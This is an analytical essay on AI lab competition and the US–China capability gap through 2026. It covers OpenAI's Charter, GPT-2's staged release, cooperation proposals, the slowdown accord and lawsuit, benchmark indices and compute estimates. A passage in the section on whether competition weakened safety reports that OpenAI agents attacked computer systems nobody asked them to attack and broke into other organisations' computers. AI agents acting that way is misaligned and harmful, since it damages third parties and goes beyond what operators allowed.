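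In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, worried more that the fear of falling behind in AI would lead a country to use unsafe systems than that it would actually fall behind. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he wrote, "There is no AI arms race." He argued that rivals in an arms race drive each other's military spending up unusually fast, and that AI was too small a part of defence budgets to have that effect. The US government planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research, including civilian research, in the 2020 financial year, while the Pentagon's whole budget was more than $700 billion. But Scharre still thought that armed forces might test their systems too little if they believed they were in a race.

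Past fears of this kind have sometimes been badly wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policymakers should beware claims of new "arms races"* draws on the history of nuclear weapons to warn governments against building up arms in response to exaggerated claims about a rival. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead of the United States in long-range missiles, when the reverse was true.

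The story of a race was also useful to the people telling it. Facebook's executives had cited Chinese competition when politicians talked about breaking up the company. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies later spread the same idea through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. A company's interest in a claim is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claim false.

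Another objection accepts that the competitors are racing but questions whether they should want to win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, since being first to build a system is no advantage if its owner can't control it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race, which cancels part of the benefit. These arguments depend on how dangerous the technology is, so someone who expects AGI to be easy to control has little reason to accept them.

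The labs' behaviour in 2019 was the best evidence against calling their competition a race. Google released BERT for free, and Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all built on it. A company that expected the winner to take nearly all the rewards would hardly have helped its rivals like this.

Publishing helped rivals less than it seemed to, since they could still struggle to reproduce the work, as Microsoft had with BERT. Labs also needed to publish in order to recruit. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accepted that the race rhetoric reflected something real, as companies were competing for a limited number of researchers. The companies were also competing for cloud customers and computing power. Kevin Scott's June 2019 email about Google's lead shows that a rival's progress could change a company's plans within weeks.

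The labs were commercial rivals, and part of that rivalry may have been a race. The rivalry affected their spending and hiring in 2019, but there is little sign that it made them less careful. OpenAI took the possibility of a race most seriously and tried several times to avoid one.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter saying it was worried that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

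OpenAI's promise addresses two of the dangers in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It lowers enmity, because OpenAI would count another lab's success as its own, and it reduces the number of teams near the finish. If rivals had believed the promise, a safety-minded lab in the lead could have slowed down without fearing that OpenAI would overtake it.

The commitment in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with such a rival and assist it was hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether the rival shared its values and how close it was. OpenAI's founders had presented the lab as a stand against corporate control of AI, so it was hard to imagine them handing their work to Google. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence. OpenAI therefore planned to compete hard until the last stage and then stop, when it had the most to give up.

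In March 2019, when it created its capped-profit company, OpenAI went further, saying it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors received little or nothing. Four months later, however, it gave Microsoft a veto over any merger. OpenAI came closest to such a merger in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman and then approached Anthropic, a rival that former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined.

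### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of the four versions of GPT-2 and withheld the training code and text. It was concerned that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI called the limited release an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work.

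| Date in 2019 | Version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | published the paper and samples of the writing |
| May | 355 million | shared larger versions with selected researchers |
| August | 774 million | reported on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | released the full model |

(The sizes are OpenAI's corrected counts, slightly higher than those in its first paper.)

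Between release stages, OpenAI could look for misuse and let outside researchers study the risks. A team at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of the model's news stories on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 and the full version 6.91, so the smaller model's stories were already nearly as credible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered that rate too low to rely on alone.

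Some critics thought that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, Nvidia's research director, complained that withholding the model kept it from academics while doing little to stop anyone with money. Others argued that releasing such models would help people defend against them. In May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model for writing fake news, and found that it was also the best detector of its own articles.

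Despite the delay, others soon had the technology. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently completed master's degrees at Brown University, released a copy of the full model, which they had trained using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. When OpenAI released its own version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive called the original concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He also credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its policy of releasing more capable systems step by step so that society has time to adjust. The outcome supports him on GPT-2, which was too unreliable to be of much use to anyone. It is weaker evidence on whether waiting was sensible in February, when nobody had tried to misuse a model of that kind.

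GPT-2 was an easy test of whether a lab would hold back under competitive pressure. OpenAI had no product or paying customers, so it lost goodwill among researchers but no sales during the nine-month delay.

### The case for cooperation

In July 2019 two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised the lab, published *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They noted that companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators set standards. They argued that these pressures might be too weak for AI, because customers could not easily judge a system's safety and regulators lacked the knowledge to set good rules.

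Companies would then face a collective action problem. Each might prefer a world in which they all spent enough on safety, but none would want to be the only one to do so. Askell and colleagues identified five things that make cooperation more likely:

- each company trusts the others to cooperate
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates
- a company that cooperates alone loses little
- a company that cheats gains little
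- everyone suffers if nobody cooperates

None of these requires a company to be generous. For example, a developer that cheats gains less if customers insist on independent tests. Askell and colleagues recommended joint research on safety, more outside oversight, rewards for companies that meet high standards, and correcting the belief that AI development has to be a contest between enemies.

This can be reconciled with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two papers concern different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind can make a lab reckless, but knowing that the rival is still carrying out its safety tests can reassure it. However, an inspector who can confirm that the tests are continuing will usually also learn something about how close the rival is.

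### Has competition weakened safety since?

Some of the clearest evidence dates from April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier testers. According to the report, people involved blamed pressure to release quickly. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which could explain part of the change. That month OpenAI also revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the rival. The clause still makes one company's precautions depend on another's, much as they do in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

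OpenAI's promise to stop competing has also faded. Desmarais (2026) noted in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that the company's April 2026 principles do not mention it. Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. But it has not stopped competing with any rival, including Anthropic, which says it puts caution ahead of speed.

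*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company dropped "safely" from the statement when it restructured. This is weaker evidence, because the 2018 Charter also gave the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and did not mention safety until the next sentence.

By 2026 the possible harm was more serious than spam. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive described how a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Models at other companies, including his own, had caused milder incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers.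 Haste to beat a rival would explain why they dismissed the concerns, but so would ordinary misjudgement.

Competition has probably made the technology arrive sooner. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without the two companies' rivalry. An earlier arrival leaves less time for safety research, even if no company skips a test.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition can also improve safety. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because researchers were scarce in 2019 and the best ones can still choose their employer. But the evidence is one executive's account of his own company's influence. He accepts that the commercial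 pressure in the other direction is "very real", and that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

The companies have cooperated at times. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests on each other's public models. They later nearly reached a further agreement to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

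In July 2026 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and elsewhere signed a statement saying that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece 2026). In September Amodei called on companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He had thought a pause pointless in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Altman supported him, and OpenAI said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

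Cooperation of this kind may be illegal. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are false.

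On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and President Trump called it "morally binding". Twelve days earlier, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had argued that companies in an outright race for customers and investors should not be left to regulate themselves. Karpf noted that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning.

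Amodei's plan partly answers this objection because it relies on outsiders who can check what a company does. Anthropic has begun giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and in November Amodei proposed writing such evaluators and limits on the speed of AI progress into law. Until Congress passes something similar, a company that signed the accord has no legal obligation under it to let evaluators in.

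## How had the 2019 competitors fared by the end of 2026?

Of the five companies in Fortune's 2019 report, Google and OpenAI had models among the world's ten best in December 2026, while Meta (formerly Facebook), Tencent and Baidu did not. Neither Tencent nor Baidu had made China's highest-rated model. The world's top model came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

The table uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, reasoning and long multi-step tasks into one number out of 100. Most of the scores come from 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) gives MiniMax's score and the minimum score for the top ten.

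| Company | Model | Score, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 62 |
| Meta | Muse Spark family | at most 51 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M4 | 47 |
| Tencent | Hunyuan family | at most 47 |
| Baidu | ERNIE family | at most 47 |

We inferred the upper limits on Meta's, Tencent's and Baidu's scores from the rankings. The top ten models all came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and scored at least 51 points, and no Chinese model scored above 47. These limits are less certain than the scores because Artificial Analysis may not have tested each company's newest model.

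### Google and OpenAI

In July 2026 Google looked like the weakest of the leading American labs. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that Google's models scored below China's best on the Artificial Analysis index and were improving too slowly to catch up. Five months later, Google's Gemini 4 Neon was level with OpenAI's best model.

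Google probably benefited from merging Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, because the two labs stopped dividing researchers and chips between separate projects. Google also kept designing its own TPUs, which made it less dependent on Nvidia than its rivals were. Alphabet reported capital spending of about $91 billion for 2025, nearly four times the 2019 figure, though much of that served search, YouTube and cloud customers.

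OpenAI had the longest lead of any lab in this period. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many tests on one scale, for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

OpenAI trained much larger versions of GPT-2 and then sold a product, ChatGPT, which brought in revenue and made it far easier to raise money. In the year to June 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft $24.1 billion, more than 450 times its total expenses for 2018. Not all of that was for computing, but OpenAI also bought computing from other suppliers.

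### Meta

Meta struggled despite having enough machines. Its capital spending, including payments on leased equipment, rose from $15.65 billion in 2019 to about $72 billion in 2025. Its Prometheus data centre was for a time the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI.

For several years Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued in an essay, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", that outside developers would help improve them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how the company later backed away from this policy. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, in favour of a closed model. In 2025 it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from its rivals at very high pay.

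Meta's new group closed most of the gap. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. The model scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a level the best American models had reached only two months earlier, according to Epoch AI. In July an updated version scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, when the leading model scored 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By December Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all pulled further ahead.

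### Tencent and Baidu

scaling01 tracks four leading Chinese labs: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu. Tencent and Baidu are not among them.

Tencent had the money to compete. It reported capital spending of 76.8 billion RMB (about $10.7 billion) for 2024, more than twice the 2019 figure. But in February 2025 it began adding DeepSeek's R1 model to WeChat's search and to its own chatbot, alongside its own model, Hunyuan. This made sense because Tencent made its money from games, advertising and social networks, and DeepSeek had released R1 for anyone to use. It also suggests that Tencent did not think Hunyuan was good enough on its own. In December 2025 Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

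Baidu started from a stronger position. Its ERNIE model led the GLUE leaderboard in December 2019, and in March 2023 it was one of the first Chinese companies to present a rival to ChatGPT. It kept its best models closed until 2025, when it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason, according to Epoch AI. It presented ERNIE 5.0 that November. Baidu spent about $3.0 billion on R&D in 2024, only slightly more than the $2.7 billion it spent in 2019, while the cost of the largest training runs had grown many times over.

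### The newcomers and their computers

Anthropic, one of the companies that overtook the 2019 competitors, got most of its computing power from cloud companies that had also invested in it. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. Google also invested, and agreed in 2025 to supply up to a million TPUs. Amazon and Google gained a large customer, much as Microsoft had with OpenAI, but unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had more than one supplier from early on.

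Amazon built an AI data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it first in the world in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers, compared with the average of about 800 MW used by the city of San Diego. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceX's AI division, although that division sells a competing model.

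The Chinese newcomers took different routes:

- DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia GPUs for its own research before the US restricted them.
- Moonshot, founded in 2023, mainly rented. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, was a lead author of XLNet, which briefly topped GLUE in 2019.
- Alibaba's Qwen team could use the company's own cloud business.
- ByteDance could draw on data centres that served TikTok and its other video apps.

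The Information reported that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China and used it to train Kimi K3 (summarised in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Tom's Hardware reported that Moonshot was still short of computing power after the model's launch in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers to serve existing ones.

Of these companies, only Alibaba was on Kai-Fu Lee's list of seven giants. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist in 2019. ByteDance was already large, but observers mostly discussed it as a rival for users' attention.

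### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models were behind by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Epoch AI could not simply average test scores to measure this, because models take different tests and some tests are much harder than others. It borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope:

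expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. For a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 155 should score 73%, and one with 145 should score 27%. With a steeper slope, the same difference in capability would produce a larger difference in scores.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best match the known results. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

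The gap in months is the time since an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score in November 2025.

These figures are less precise than they look. Plausible scores for Kimi K2.6 range from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is about equal to the best estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading American model of the same month. The average gap across many models is more reliable than the gap for any one model.

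### Did China catch up in July 2026?

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best American models at building web pages.

scaling01 showed how much the answer depended on the measure. By the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. By a preliminary estimate on Epoch AI's scale, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Kimi K3 was especially good at those. It did worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below an OpenAI model from seven months earlier.

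The gap is also larger when measured against the American frontier than against a model that a Chinese lab has already matched. In April 2026 Anthropic showed Mythos Preview to selected customers without releasing it generally. Its score was estimated at 161 by scaling01, who projected that Moonshot would match it in late December, about eight and a half months after it appeared. Kimi K3's gap of about five months was measured against a weaker American model. When the leading country is improving quickly, its rival may need longer to reach the current frontier than it took to reach an earlier one.

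| Measure | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | best available at each date | 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's scale, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M4 | 18 points |

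CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two whose questions were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on the answers. This may be one reason CAISI found a larger American lead than some other estimates. The government has an interest in finding such a lead, but CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests.

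The 18-point gap between the best American and Chinese models in December 2026 is hard to compare with the four-point gap Huxiu reported for January, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October to give more weight to private questions and complex tasks. The gap on the new tests was 12 points at first. It grew to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Only those last six points of the increase clearly reflect faster American progress. The new tests may well be better, as 祁 argues, but in that case China was further behind in January than the old index suggested.

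### Why Stanford found almost no gap

Stanford's *AI Index 2026* concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed" and noted that they had traded first place several times (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record.

Stanford measured the gap between models in test scores, while Epoch AI measured it in time. A model that answers 94% of a test's questions correctly is only three points behind one that answers 97%, but it makes twice as many mistakes, and closing that gap might take months. Scores also bunch together once several models approach the maximum. Leading on one test is easier than leading across many, so Chinese models could top some rankings without reaching the frontier of Epoch AI's index.

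A lead in research is better measured in months. A 3% difference might not matter at all to a company choosing a model to answer customers' questions.

### Comparing the computers

The gap in computing was much larger than the gap in models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. CAISI (2026) reported that Zhipu's revenue that year was $105 million.

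Researchers compare chips by converting them to "H100-equivalents". They divide a chip's peak speed at low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's B300 as about 2.5.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The estimate that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 is based on their figure.

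The true number could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the highest figure would be only about 12% of Colossus 2.

Power explains more of the gap in computing than chips do. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site's computers use 170 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has 14 times as much computing with between five and six times as much power, because its chips provide about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. China has plenty of electricity, but it can't easily use more of it to make up for a shortage of good chips.

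Horinger reached its present size in August 2026, two years after a Google site in Nebraska held the world record with about the same capacity. By this comparison, China's largest data centres were two years behind, though Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites might be slightly larger than Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei.

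In addition to using domestic sites, Chinese companies rented about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2026, or 12 times the capacity of Horinger, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. This was forecast to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but a few weeks after that forecast, the US began to require licences for such arrangements.

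### Why was the gap only months?

If computing is so important, a lab with a tenth as much should be years behind. It isn't, partly because the whole field moves so quickly. A rough calculation converts a shortage of computing into time:

gap in months = 12 × log(ratio of computing) ÷ log(yearly growth)

| Ratio of computing | Yearly growth | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 times | 20 months |
| 10 | 12 times | 11 months |
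| 3 | 12 times | 5 months |

The computing used in the largest training runs has grown a little over fourfold a year since 2019, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing has about as much as the leader had 20 months earlier. The smaller lab is less far behind in results, because it can use today's methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, the leader's effective computing grows twelvefold a year and the gap falls to 11 months. This calculation assumes that rate of improvement and treats all labs' methods as equally good.

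Getting from 11 months to five requires an advantage that helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers three candidates, two of which are that Chinese labs might invent better methods or might copy American ones. DeepSeek did develop several methods that saved computing, but testing a new method at scale takes a lot of computing, and American labs can adopt whatever DeepSeek publishes. Several Chinese labs copied American methods after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, but working out the details takes time and experiments.

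The strongest candidate is training on a better model's answers, which people in the field loosely call distillation. A lab asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the replies, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error how to produce answers that good.

DeepSeek showed how well this can work by training smaller models on R1's output. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 62.1% after this training, but one with 1.5 billion reached only 33.8%, so there is a limit to how much a weak model can learn this way. Epoch AI's author guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing "several times" but does not close it. That would be roughly enough to produce the five months in the table.

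In February 2026 Anthropic accused teams connected with DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 accounts to collect answers from more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not confirmed the details. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which was arguing for new restrictions, went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities taken from American models. Nobody has measured how much of that progress would have happened anyway. In October, according to Parekh's summary, DeepSeek's researchers estimated that losing all access to distillation (training on another model's answers) could widen the three-to-six-month gap to nine months.

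The real gap may also have been larger than published results showed, because American labs sometimes had stronger models than they released and Chinese companies chose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, none of which tested long documents or cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American lab reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build software attacks about as well as Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The House committee treated this as a break with the old assumption that China was six months behind, though five months is not very different.

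This small gap may widen. Leading labs now use their models to do AI research, and a better model should help them build the next one faster. 祁 cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, probably for this reason. If so, a lab with worse models would also improve them more slowly.

### Would capital and computing decide?

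OpenAI's 2019 bet on computing was mostly right. No lab reached the frontier after 2022 without very large amounts of computing, and OpenAI could not have reached it on the donations it was receiving in 2018. Epoch AI considers computing the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

Among companies with enough computing power to compete, the amount they had was a poor guide to how they ranked. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, but Grok 4 scored 147 and GPT-5 scored 150. Both compute figures are speculative, though an error would have to be very large to reverse the comparison. Meta and Amazon had enormous data centres but no model in the top ten. In January 2025, DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute.

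Access to computers mattered more than owning them. Anthropic reached first place using machines that belonged to Amazon, Google and others, though it could do so only because those companies were willing to supply a competitor.

### Would the seven giants win?

By December 2026 Google was the only one of Lee's seven giants with a model in the top ten. OpenAI, which Lee had left out, and Anthropic held the other places. In China, Moonshot and MiniMax had passed Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

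The giants still benefited from the competition. Microsoft held 27% of OpenAI after their 2025 agreement, Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, and all three rented out the machines that newcomers needed. Lee's list was a much better forecast of who would profit from AI than of who would build the best models.

Lee's reasoning was more clearly wrong than his list. He thought data from users would be decisive, but OpenAI had no users when it trained GPT-3, and Anthropic started with none. Video may be an exception. 祁 ranks ByteDance's Seedance among the leading video models and suggests that TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, give the company an advantage. But 祁 also notes that there is no public proof that ByteDance trained Seedance on users' videos.

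### Would China overtake the United States?

China did not overtake the United States at the frontier of AI. Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt had expected it to do so around the middle of the 2020s. Jeffrey Ding was right when he told Congress in 2019 that China was not about to overtake. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reported that Chinese executives were themselves cautious by early 2026. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that the gap might be "actually widening".

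Lee made a narrower forecast, that China would be slightly ahead in AI products by about 2023. An index of model capability cannot show whether he was right. ChatGPT, the most prominent AI product that year, was American, but China later took the lead in open-weight models. The House committee found that these models were widely used across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as closed ones.

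The price advantage was shrinking by December 2026. Huxiu reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index at an average cost of $1.01 per task. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08. A company can still download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, which OpenAI does not allow with GPT-6.2.
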